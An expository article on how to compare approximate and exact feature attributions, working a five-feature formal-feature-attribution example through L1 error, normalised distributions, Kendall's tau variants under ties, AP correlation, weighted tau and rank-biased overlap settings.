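# Comparing approximate and exact feature rankings with Kendall's tau, rank-biased overlap and KL divergence

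## What is compared when an approximate attribution is checked against an exact one?

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single decision by a machine-learning model. The model takes an input made up of features, such as a loan applicant's age, income and credit score or the pixels of an image, and returns an output. An attribution method scores each feature by how much it contributed to that output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes these scores as a vector that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the features.

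Computing the scores in full from their definition gives the exact attribution. This is often too slow, so practitioners use faster procedures that sample or stop early, which give an approximate attribution. To evaluate such a procedure, researchers run it on cases small enough for the exact computation and measure how much the two lists of scores differ. Kendall's tau and rank-biased overlap (RBO) compare the order of the features, while KL divergence treats the scores as a probability distribution. Converting the scores to a ranking or a distribution removes some of the differences between the two lists before they are compared.

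### Why exact scores are expensive

The best-known scores are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised them in game theory as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who can form coalitions. In machine learning the features are the players, and the value $v(S)$ of a set of features $S$ is usually the average output of the model when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the others vary. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of the change that $i$ makes when it joins each possible set of other features:

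$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The formula needs $v$ for all $2^n$ subsets of $N$, which means 32 evaluations for five features and about a million for twenty. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore reports exact Shapley values only for datasets with few features.

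*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists exact algorithms for models whose structure is known, including decision trees. For a model that one can only query, the usual approach is sampling. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes the basic version, which draws subsets at random and averages the changes. The average is unbiased, but two runs can disagree about which features matter most. On a dataset with 101 features, Fumagalli and colleagues allowed their estimators 11,126 evaluations, while the full sum would take about $2.5\times10^{30}$.

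### Exact for one definition

An exact score is exact for one definition of importance, and definitions differ. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model with two binary features. Its output is 1 whenever feature 1 equals 1. When feature 1 equals 0, the output is 3/2 or −1/2, depending on feature 2. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone determines the output.

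The Shapley values give the opposite result. The average output is 3/4 with neither feature fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 5/4 with feature 2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Adding feature 1 first raises the average by 1/4, and adding it second lowers the average by 1/4, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 gets 1/4. None of this is due to sampling error. Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading. One could reply that Shapley values measure shifts in average output, and that the average shift for feature 1 is zero. Either way, a procedure that returned 0 and 1/4 would pass every check against exact Shapley values.

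Sarpong and Commey point out that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Comparing Shapley estimates with exact scores of another kind therefore mixes sampling error with the difference between the two definitions. Only a comparison between scores that share a definition isolates the approximation error.

### Abductive explanations and formal feature attribution

Formal feature attribution (FFA) builds on logical guarantees where Shapley values build on averages. Write $\kappa$ for the classifier and $v$ for the input. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a minimal set $X$ of features whose values alone guarantee the decision:

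$$\forall x:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i\in X}x_i=v_i\Bigr)\rightarrow\kappa(x)=\kappa(v)$$

If the features in $X$ keep their present values, the decision stays the same however the others change. "Minimal" means that no smaller subset of $X$ has this property.

A decision can have several AXps. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three AXps: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Someone who sees only the first AXp cannot tell whether the credit score mattered.

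Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, proposed to summarise the whole set. The FFA of a feature is the share of all AXps that contain it:

$$\mathrm{FFA}(i)=\frac{|\{X\in\mathbb{A}: i\in X\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all AXps for the decision. In the loan case each of the four features scores 1/3. In the two-feature model above the only AXp is {1}, so FFA gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0, which reverses the Shapley order. The definition carries over to quite different systems. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, use it for automata that accept or reject words, with the characters of the word as features.

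FFA has critics of its own. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, consider a decision with the AXps {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Features 2 to 5 each score 2/3 and feature 1 scores 1/3, although feature 1 is enough by itself and each of the others needs four companions. Yu and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about length with a weighted variant, WFFA, in which an AXp counts for less the larger it is:

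$$\mathrm{WFFA}(i)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|}\sum_{X\in\mathbb{A},\ i\in X}\frac{1}{|X|}$$

Under WFFA, feature 1 still gets 1/3, but features 2 to 5 drop to 2/15. Working independently, Biradar and colleagues equate FFA with the Holler-Packel index and WFFA with the Deegan-Packel index, both older measures of voting power.

Both versions need every AXp, and there can be a great many. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), which calls AXps "sufficient reasons", reports 482,185,073,664 of them for one decision tree and one image of a handwritten digit. Large counts may partly result from the definition, which covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can increase the number of redundant AXps.

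A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision. The AXps are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every AXp. An algorithm can therefore use explanations of either kind to find more of the other. It can stop at any time and compute an approximate FFA from the AXps it has found.

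*Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) proves that computing FFA is #P-hard even when all the contrastive explanations are known. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In the paper's tests on small images and short texts, the algorithm with the lowest average time took between two seconds and eight hours to compute the exact FFA of one decision.

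### A five-feature example

An example is a classifier with five features, A to E, each 0 or 1. Its output is yes if at least one of the pairs AB, AC, AD, AE, BC and BD has both features equal to 1, and no otherwise. In the instance to explain, all five features are 1, so the output is yes.

Fixing any one of the six pairs at 1 guarantees a yes, whatever values the other three features take. No single feature guarantees a yes, and neither does a larger set that contains none of the pairs. For example, with C, D and E fixed at 1, the answer is still no if A and B are 0. The six pairs are therefore the AXps. The contrastive explanations are {A, B}, {A, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. Feature A appears in four of the six pairs, B in three, C and D in two each, and E in one.

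Now suppose someone stops the enumeration early, after finding AB, BC, BD and AC. Each of these is a genuine AXp, so the error comes entirely from the two that are missing, AD and AE. Both contain A, so A's score falls relative to B's. E appears only in AE, so it is missing from the result.

| Feature | Exact FFA | Approximate FFA | Absolute difference | Exact distribution | Approximate distribution |
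|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/6 | 2/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| C | 2/6 | 2/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| D | 2/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| E | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |

### Raw scores

The most direct comparison subtracts one score from the other, feature by feature. The sum of the absolute differences is the L1 error, or Manhattan distance, which Yu and colleagues use for FFA. In the example, this error is 5/6, or about 0.83.

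The L1 error reflects every change in a score but not the pattern of the changes. Another approximation could give A a score of 1, B 2/3, C and D 1/2 each, and E 1/6. Its L1 error would also be 5/6, but it would keep the features in their exact order, whereas the early stop puts B above A. A user would therefore identify the most important feature correctly with this approximation but not with the early stop.

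Raw errors are also hard to compare across cases. FFA scores stay between 0 and 1, so the L1 error cannot exceed the number of features, but that ceiling rises with the size of the input. Errors in Shapley values are even harder to compare because the values have the units of the model's output. Fumagalli and colleagues report mean squared errors (the average of the squared differences) from about 0.0000005 to 0.13 for their own estimator on eight datasets. Some of that spread presumably reflects how hard the datasets are, and some reflects differences in scale.

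### The distribution

Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns an attribution into a distribution of non-negative shares that add up to one. KL divergence needs its inputs in this form.

FFA scores add up to the average size of an AXp, because an AXp with $k$ features adds one count to each of them. In the example, every AXp has two features, so both columns sum to 2 and need rescaling to sum to one. WFFA scores need no rescaling. An AXp of size $k$ gives $1/k$ to each of its $k$ features, one unit in all, and dividing by the number of AXps makes the total one.

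Normalised FFA and WFFA can differ. They are equal in the five-feature example because all the AXps have the same size. In the loan case, normalised FFA gives each of the four features 1/4, while WFFA gives 1/3 each to credit score and bank balance and 1/6 each to age and purpose. The difference may be small in practice, since Yu and colleagues found the two almost identical after normalisation in their experiments.

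Normalising removes the overall level of the scores. Suppose one classifier answers yes only when all five features are 1, and another answers yes when at least one of them is. For the instance with all features at 1, the first has a single AXp of size five, so each feature has an FFA of 1. The second has five AXps of size one, so each feature has an FFA of 1/5. The L1 error between the two attributions is 4. After normalisation, every feature scores 1/5 in both, so no comparison of the distributions can distinguish a decision that depends on every feature from one that any single feature secures. In the earlier five-feature example, both attributions total 2, so normalising hides no difference in level and only halves the L1 error, to about 0.42.

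### The ranking

Sorting the features by score gives a ranking. In the exact ranking, A is first, B is second, C and D tie for third, and E is last. In the approximate ranking, B is first, A and C tie for second, D is next, and E is last. Dividing the scores by a positive total doesn't change their order, so the raw scores and the distribution give the same ranking.

A ranking omits the size of the gaps between scores. A leads B by 1/6 in the exact scores, but the ranking would be the same if the lead were a thousandth. The two orderings alone therefore do not show whether a swap involves features with nearly equal scores, which may be harmless, or features with scores far apart, which is a serious mistake.

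There are good reasons to compare only the order of the features and ignore the values of their scores. Goldwasser and Hooker argue that the order often matters more, and give the example of a scientist who uses a model to predict disease risk from genetic profiles and then studies the top-ranked genes. An approximation that doubles every score is as useful to her as the exact attribution, because it leaves the order unchanged.

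### Signed scores

Unlike FFA scores, Shapley values can be negative, when a feature lowers the output. Negative scores cannot serve as probabilities, and if positive and negative scores cancel, their sum may be zero and cannot be used to normalize them. The common remedy is to take absolute values before normalizing. Yu and colleagues did this before comparing FFA with the scores of SHAP, a widely used tool that estimates Shapley values, and of LIME, which fits a simple model around the input.

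Taking absolute values is reasonable in a comparison with FFA, which doesn't indicate the direction of a feature's effect. But it hides sign errors when approximate Shapley values are compared with exact ones. If a feature's exact score is 0.3 and its estimate is −0.3, the absolute values are identical even though the estimate is off by 0.6 and has the wrong direction.

The choice between signed scores and absolute values can also change the ranking. In another small model from Létoffé and colleagues, three features have exact Shapley values of 0, 0.083 and −0.5. The third feature ranks last by signed score but first by absolute value. In their experiments, they compared both orders separately.

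## What does Kendall's tau measure, and what do ties do to it?

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of features at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature ahead, and discordant if they put different features ahead. The statistician Maurice Kendall introduced the coefficient in 1938. It is the number of concordant pairs $C$ minus the number of discordant pairs $D$, divided by the number of all pairs:

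$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

When neither ranking has ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, and tau equals 1 minus twice the share of discordant pairs. *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall’s τ* (Valz and McLeod) gives this as $\tau=1-4D/(n(n-1))$, where $D$ is the number of discordant pairs and $n$ is the number of ranked items. A tau of 0.8 means that one pair in ten is in reverse order. Identical rankings give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and 0 means that half of the pairs agree. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) expresses tau as $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that a randomly drawn pair has the same order in both rankings.

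Exchanging two neighbours changes the order of exactly one pair, so $D$ is also the smallest number of such exchanges that turns one ranking into the other. Each exchange counted in $D$ lowers tau by 0.2 when there are five features and by 0.0004 when there are 100, which makes it awkward to use the same threshold for rankings of different lengths. Yilmaz and colleagues report that search engine researchers often regard two rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more as "effectively equivalent". With five untied features, only the identical order reaches 0.9, while with 100, up to 247 of the 4,950 pairs can be in reverse order.

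### What a random order scores

A random order has an expected tau of 0, because each pair is as likely to agree with the exact ranking as to disagree. The tau of a single random order can still be far from 0 when there are few features.

Valz and McLeod derive its size from one observation. Go through a random order from first to last, and at position $j$ count the earlier features that belong after the feature at $j$. This count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $j-1$, whatever the counts at the other positions, so its variance is $(j^2-1)/12$. The sum of the counts is $D$, whose variance is therefore $n(n-1)(2n+5)/72$. Converting $D$ to tau gives

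$$\mathrm{Var}(\tau)=\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

The standard deviation of tau expected by chance is 0.41 for five features, 0.22 for 12 and 0.07 for 100. A tau of 0.4 is thus about one standard deviation above chance with five features, and almost six with 100.

For very short lists, one can count the possible orders to find how often a random one reaches a given tau. Rider (1952), in *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data*, lists all 24 orders of four objects, of which four (16.7%) have a tau of 0.67 or more. Five features have 120 orders, of which 14 have at most two discordant pairs, so about one random order in nine reaches a tau of 0.6. For longer lists, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* recommends special tables up to ten items and a normal approximation beyond that. One such table, University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall’s Rank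 Correlation Coefficient τ̂*, gives critical values of 0.8 for five items and 0.394 for 12, which random orders reach at most 5% of the time.

A significant tau shows only that an approximate attribution matches the exact ranking better than a random ranking would, which we should expect of any procedure that builds its scores from genuine AXps. The chance distribution is more useful as a warning that, with only a few features, even a random ranking would often produce a fairly high tau.

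### The example, pair by pair

The formula above doesn't specify how to count a tied pair, which is neither concordant nor discordant. The five-feature example has one tied pair in each ranking.

| Pair | Exact FFA | Approximate FFA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A ahead | B ahead | discordant |
| A, C | A ahead | tie | tied in the approximation |
| A, D | A ahead | A ahead | concordant |
| A, E | A ahead | A ahead | concordant |
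| B, C | B ahead | B ahead | concordant |
| B, D | B ahead | B ahead | concordant |
| B, E | B ahead | B ahead | concordant |
| C, D | tie | C ahead | tied in the exact result |
| C, E | C ahead | C ahead | concordant |
| D, E | D ahead | D ahead | concordant |

There are seven concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so $C-D=6$. Three common coefficients divide this 6 by different numbers.

Tau-a keeps the original denominator of ten pairs and comes to 0.60. Tau-b reduces the denominator according to the number of tied pairs in each ranking, $t_X$ and $t_Y$:

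$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{n(n-1)/2-t_X}\,\sqrt{n(n-1)/2-t_Y}}$$

Here both square roots are of 10 − 1 = 9, so tau-b is 6/9, or 0.67. The statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal proposed another measure, gamma, in the 1950s. It leaves out every pair tied in either ranking, so the denominator is $C+D=8$ and gamma is 6/8, or 0.75. All three measures are equal when there are no ties.

The choice can affect whether an approximation seems to improve. Suppose the enumeration had stopped after its first AXp, AB. Features A and B would then score 1, and the other three 0. This ranking correctly puts A and B above C, D and E, which gives six concordant pairs and no discordant ones, but it ties the features within each group.

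| Compared with the exact FFA | Concordant | Discordant | Tau-a | Tau-b | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact FFA itself | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Approximation after four AXps | 7 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Approximation after one AXp | 6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Any attribution with all features tied | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Between the first AXp and the fourth, the L1 error halves from 1.67 to 0.83, but tau-a stays the same and tau-b and gamma fall. Gamma is 1 after a single AXp because it covers only the pairs that the approximation has separated. An approximation with many ties can therefore have a high gamma even though it orders few pairs. Tau-b has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

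The last row of the table follows from the denominators. If one ranking is entirely tied, it has no untied pairs, so tau-b becomes 0 divided by 0. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, gives a geometric picture that goes back to a 1945 paper by Kendall. The picture represents each ranking as a list with one entry per pair, which is +1 or −1 depending on the pair's order, or 0 for a tie. Tau-b is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. An entirely tied ranking is a list of zeros, which has no direction, so its angle with the other list is undefined.

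This happens with exact attributions too. A classifier that answers yes only when all five features are 1 gives every feature the same FFA, and tau-b is then undefined for every approximation, including a perfect one. A researcher who averages tau-b over many decisions has to drop such cases or assign them a value, and that choice can change the average.

### What a tie means

Tau-a and tau-b measure different things. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, trace both to Kendall's work on ties. In both, a tie means that the items have a true order but whoever ranked them could not tell what it was.

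Tau-a suits a comparison with a reference ranking, where the observer should have separated the tied items. It keeps the tied pairs in the denominator, but they add nothing to the numerator. The result equals the average tau over all ways of breaking the ties. In the example, the four ways to break the two ties give taus of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.6. An observer who ties everything gets 0, the same as the expected score of a random guess.

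Tau-b suits comparisons between two observers when neither one's ranking is a reference for the other. There is then no basis for saying that either observer should have separated a tied pair, so tau-b uses a smaller denominator to allow for the information lost to ties. If all items are tied, there is no evidence of agreement or disagreement, so it makes sense to leave tau-b undefined.

An exact attribution can have many ties, unlike the reference that Urbano and Marrero describe, so having one as a reference does not clearly favour tau-a. The exact scores of C and D are equal, and no further computation would separate them. The approximation's tie between A and C, however, would be broken by the two missing AXps. Tau-a does not distinguish between these cases, so even the exact attribution scores only 0.90 against itself.

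Urbano and Marrero left ties that represent true equality for future work. In a bachelor's thesis, *The Definition of a New Correlation Variant for Rankings With Ties*, Gazeel (2025) sets out the properties that a variant for such ties should have and arrives at a distance that John Kemeny described in 1959. A pair in reverse order adds 2 to the distance, a pair tied in only one ranking adds 1, and a pair tied in both adds nothing. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the variant gives 1 for the exact attribution against itself and 0.6 for the approximation after four AXps. It suits exact attributions better than tau-a does because it counts a reproduced genuine tie as agreement. However, it is new and little used, so its values are hard to compare with published ones.

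Where ties do reflect missing knowledge, the true tau may be far from the reported one. Tsatsanis (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty due to Ties in Rank Correlation Coefficients*, also a bachelor's thesis, compares two rankings of five items, each with a three-way tie. Tau-a is 0.5 and tau-b is 0.71, but tau can be as low as 0 or as high as 1 depending on how the ties are broken. Tsatsanis gives an algorithm for finding the lowest and highest values without trying every combination, and proposes reporting them alongside tau. In tests on real search-engine rankings, the range was sometimes wide even where tau-a or tau-b was above 0.9.

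### Many zeros, and what software computes

Ties are common in formal feature attribution. Every feature that appears in no AXp scores exactly 0, and in an image this can include most of the background. Stopping the enumeration early adds more ties, because after $k$ AXps every score is a multiple of 1/$k$ from 0 to 1. Four AXps therefore give at most five distinct scores, however many features there are. Sampled Shapley values tend to have the opposite problem, because noise can separate two features whose exact values are equal.

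Ties can have a large effect on tau. Suppose 60 of 100 features score 0 in both the exact and the approximate attribution, and the approximation identifies the other 40 correctly but orders them at random, with no further ties. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,400 pair a non-zero feature with a zero feature, and all of these are concordant. Another 780 pairs lie among the 40 non-zero features, where concordant and discordant pairs cancel out on average. The remaining 1,770 are ties in both rankings. Tau-a averages 2,400/4,950, or 0.48, and tau-b averages 2,400/3,180, or 0.75. Tau for the 40 non-zero features alone, which measures how well the approximation orders the relevant features, averages 0.

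Careless handling of ties can raise tau further. Many sorting routines give every item its own rank and leave tied items in their original order. Such a routine would put the 60 zeros in the same order in both attributions, which would turn 1,770 tied pairs into concordant ones and raise the average tau to 0.84. In the five-feature example, breaking ties alphabetically gives 0.8, the highest of the four possible values. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found the same inflation in rank-biased overlap when they broke ties by document number.

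Because these figures all describe the same approximation, a paper that reports "Kendall's tau" for attributions with ties has to name the variant. Readers can sometimes infer it from the software. The Python library SciPy computes tau-b by default, offers tau-c as an option, and has no function for tau-a. R's standard correlation test also reports tau-b when there are ties, as Barradas (2012) explained on the R mailing list in *Kendall package tau-a, b, and c*. The help page for R's basic correlation function didn't specify which tau it computed, so Parkhurst (2014), whose data had "especially lots of zeroes", asked the same list in *details of cor function*.

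An unlabelled tau from a recent study is therefore probably tau-b. That variant is meant for comparing two observers without a reference, whereas this check measures an approximate ranking's accuracy against the exact one. Using tau-b isn't necessarily a mistake, because tau-a penalizes genuine ties in the exact result. Reporting both variants, along with the number of tied pairs in each ranking, would let readers see how much of the score depends on how ties are handled.

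### Gaps and positions

Like any comparison of rankings, tau ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a tiny change that reverses two nearly equal scores can lower tau as much as any other reversal. This especially affects attributions with many small, nearly equal scores, where small errors can reverse many pairs that hardly matter.

The position of a disagreement in the ranking doesn't affect tau either. With five features, swapping the top two or the bottom two lowers tau from 1 to 0.8. With 100 features, only 45 of the 4,950 pairs are between two of the ten most important, so an approximation could reverse the order of those ten, rank everything else correctly, and still have a tau of 0.98.

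Yilmaz and colleagues found a real case of this in TREC 8, one round of an evaluation campaign for search engines. They compared a full evaluation with a limited one that judged only the top document each system returned. Tau between the two rankings was 0.733 overall, but −0.378 among the ten best systems and 0.955 among the ten worst. The limited evaluation could identify the weak systems, but it was worse than guessing at the more important task of ordering the strong ones.

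Their remedy, AP correlation, takes its name from average precision, a standard score for search results. Pick any feature in the approximate ranking except the first, then pick one of the features above it, and check whether the two are in the right order. With $C(i)$ as the number of features above position $i$ that belong above the feature at $i$, the coefficient is

$$\tau_{ap}=\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1}-1$$

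AP correlation gives more weight to errors near the top, because features there have few others above them. Swapping the top two of five features lowers the coefficient by 0.5, while swapping the bottom two lowers it by 0.125. When errors are equally likely at every position, AP correlation and tau have the same expected value, so a clear difference between them suggests that the errors cluster at one end. The original definition of AP correlation assumes no ties. Urbano and Marrero later defined versions that correspond to tau-a and tau-b.

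Vigna weights the pairs directly, and his definition allows for ties. A pair's weight is the sum of the reciprocals of its two ranks, so the pair at ranks 1 and 2 has weight 1 + 1/2 and the pair at ranks 4 and 5 has weight 1/4 + 1/5. Vigna computes the coefficient with the ranks from each list and averages the two results. Swapping the top two of five features lowers the coefficient by 0.33, and swapping the bottom two lowers it by 0.10. For the early-stopped approximation in the example, the weighted coefficient is lower than tau-b (0.54 against 0.67) because the one discordant pair is the two most important features.

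Vigna's main test used about four million pages of the English Wikipedia, ranked by several measures of importance. Ranking by the number of incoming links and by PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, produced very similar lists of top pages, yet tau was only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links it was 0.31, so disorder among low-ranked pages had lowered the overall figure. The weighted coefficient for the full rankings was 0.95. Tau also overstated the agreement between two measures of how near a page is to all others. It was 0.92, although one of the measures filled its top places with obscure, almost isolated pages. The weighted coefficient for that pair was 0.28.

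These results depend on how fast the weights fall. Weights that fell only logarithmically gave Vigna almost the same values as ordinary tau. Weights that fell in inverse proportion to the square of the rank gave 1.00 for every pair of measures except those involving the faulty one, because the top few pages outweighed all the rest. Reciprocal-rank weights are a compromise between the two. Vigna justifies them partly by how well their results match the visible similarity of the top lists.

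## What does rank-biased overlap measure, and how much depends on its settings?

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of a ranking, as AP correlation and Vigna's coefficient do, but it compares the sets of features that two rankings place in their top one, top two, top three and so on, rather than counting pairs. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results. Two search engines return long lists for the same query, each list stops at an arbitrary point, and each contains pages that the other lacks. The top matters most because few people read far down. Webber and his co-authors wanted a measure that handles these conditions and whose bounds can only tighten as more of each list becomes available.

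Attributions are simpler to compare than search results because the exact and approximate attributions both score every feature. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025), which compares rankings of patterns found in graphs, gives two reasons for preferring RBO to Kendall's tau: tau requires both rankings to contain the same objects, and it treats every rank as equally important. Only the second applies when checking an approximate attribution against an exact one. However, the RBO formula still includes the parts that deal with missing items, and they strongly affect the scores of short, complete rankings.

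### Agreement and persistence

Write $S_{:d}$ and $T_{:d}$ for the first $d$ features of two rankings $S$ and $T$. The agreement at depth $d$ is the proportion that they share:

$$A_d=\frac{|S_{:d}\cap T_{:d}|}{d}$$

RBO is a weighted average of the agreements at all depths:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

The persistence $p$, which lies between 0 and 1, comes from a model of a person who reads down both lists together. After each rank, the person continues to the next with probability $p$ and otherwise stops. The probability of stopping at depth $d$ is therefore $(1-p)p^{d-1}$, which is the weight of $A_d$ in the formula. RBO is the expected agreement at the depth where the person stops. The average stopping depth is $1/(1-p)$, which is 2 for a persistence of 0.5, 5 for 0.8, 10 for 0.9 and 20 for 0.95.

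At $p=0.9$, depths 1 to 10 carry $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of the weight. The top ten items carry more, 86%, because they also belong to every deeper set. At depth 20, for example, they make up half of the set.

### Bounds and extrapolation

The sum covers infinitely many depths, but real lists are finite, so Webber and his co-authors defined a lower bound, an upper bound and an estimate between them. *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) illustrates all three with the lists (f, a, d, c, b, g) and (a, f, d, g, c, e). The agreements at the six depths are 0, 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. With $p=0.8$, their weighted sum is 0.485, and the unseen depths hold 26% of the total weight.

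The lower bound assumes that no further items match. The five items already shared stay shared, so the agreement declines gradually to 5/7, 5/8 and so on, and the score is 0.619. The upper bound assumes that the unseen items match as early as possible, which gives 0.747. The extrapolated score assumes that the last visible agreement, 5/6, continues forever, and comes to 0.703. Researchers usually report this last figure. For two lists of equal length $n$, it is

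$$\mathrm{RBO}_{\mathrm{ext}}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n}p^{\,d-1}A_d+p^{\,n}A_n$$

The assumption of constant agreement can fail because agreement may be low in the visible part of the rankings and then climb towards 1, as Yordanov (2024) points out in a bachelor's thesis, *On the Extrapolation of Rank-Biased Overlap and the Assumption of Constant Agreement*. This can happen when someone compares only the top ten features of two attributions, because agreement between two rankings of the same features must eventually reach 1. Yordanov simulated this with 5,000 pairs of rankings of the same 2,000 items, of which at most the first 45 were visible. He tried three replacements for the constant, but the simple ones barely captured the visible trend and the flexible ones followed it too closely.

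With complete attributions there is nothing to guess. Both rankings contain all $n$ features, so $A_n=1$ and the extrapolation adds exactly $p^n$.

### The example at two settings

Breaking the ties in the five-feature example alphabetically gives the exact order A, B, C, D, E and the approximate order B, A, C, D, E. Their agreement is 0 at depth 1 and 1 at every other depth. Depth 1 has weight $1-p$, so the RBO is $1-(1-p)=p$, which is 0.90 at $p=0.9$ and 0.50 at $p=0.5$.

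More generally, exchanging the features at ranks $k$ and $k+1$ changes only the agreement at depth $k$, by $1/k$. This lowers RBO by $(1-p)p^{k-1}/k$.

| Ranks exchanged, five features | Loss in tau | Loss in RBO, p = 0.9 | Loss in RBO, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

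In RBO, a mistake at the very top can outweigh several mistakes below it. Suppose another approximation returned A, C, E, D, B, which puts the second most important feature last. Its RBO at $p=0.9$ is 0.91, slightly above the 0.90 for B, A, C, D, E, even though its tau is 0.2 compared with 0.8. The order that starts with A is better for someone who will act on a single feature, but B, A, C, D, E is better for someone who will examine two, because it has the right pair at the top.

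As the persistence $p$ approaches 0, RBO measures only whether both rankings have the same feature in first place. As $p$ approaches 1, the score of any two complete rankings approaches 1, because almost all the weight moves to depths at or beyond the last feature.

### Different formulas under the same name

Several recent papers stop the sum at the end of the list and leave out the final term $p^nA_n$. Identical lists then score $1-p^n$ instead of 1. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) uses this version to compare lists of recommendations, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of the reward models used to rate AI answers, uses it with $p=0.8$. *GUDA* (2026), which ranks groups of training images by their influence on an image generator, also uses it, but notes that the highest possible score is 0.815 with 16 groups and $p=0.9$. With five items and the same $p$, the highest possible score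 is 0.41.

Overlooking the ceiling can affect how a result is interpreted. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put the same questions to four AI search engines day after day and compared the sources cited. The average Jaccard similarity of two lists (the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources across both lists) was between 0.34 and 0.42. RBO was lower, between 0.21 and 0.26, and they took this as a sign that the order changes as well as the sources. But cut-off RBO can be lower than Jaccard similarity even when the order doesn't change. For example, two answers that cite the same five sources in the same order have a Jaccard similarity of 1 and a cut-off RBO of 0.41.

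Schulte and colleagues deliberately chose the cut-off sum as a cautious lower bound for lists of varying length, and they report the figure of 0.41 themselves. This bound is lower than necessary because the sum treats agreement as 0 after the last item, even though items already found in both lists remain shared. Webber and colleagues' lower bound accounts for this and gives 0.67 for two identical lists of five.

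*Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) defines rank-biased overlap without a persistence parameter, as the plain average of the agreements from depth 1 to $n$. At least one Python implementation also returns this average unless the user sets $p$. The paper gives the lowest possible score as 0.5, for a list and its reverse. This is correct for two or three items, but the minimum is 0.42 for five and approaches 0.31 for long lists. A random ordering of a long list would score about 0.5 on average.

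The order B, A, C, D, E shows how much the scores from these versions can differ. Compared with the exact order at $p=0.9$, it has an extrapolated score of 0.90, a lower bound of 0.57 and a cut-off sum of 0.31. The plain average is 0.80. A published RBO is therefore hard to interpret without both the formula and the persistence.

### The lowest possible score

RBO is 0 only when two lists share no items. This can happen with search results, or with lists of the ten most likely words for two topics in a topic model, which *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) compares. It cannot happen when both lists rank the same features, because every feature appears in both by depth $n$.

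Reversing a list gives the lowest score, because the overlap is then as small as possible at every depth. For five features, the agreements between a list and its reverse at depths 1 to 5 are 0, 0, 1/3, 3/4 and 1. At $p=0.9$, the extrapolated score is 0.74. Most of that score is the same for any order, because depth 5 and everything beyond it carry $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the weight, and the agreement there is always 1. The score falls to 0.15 at $p=0.5$, and to less than 0.01 with 100 features at $p=0.9$.

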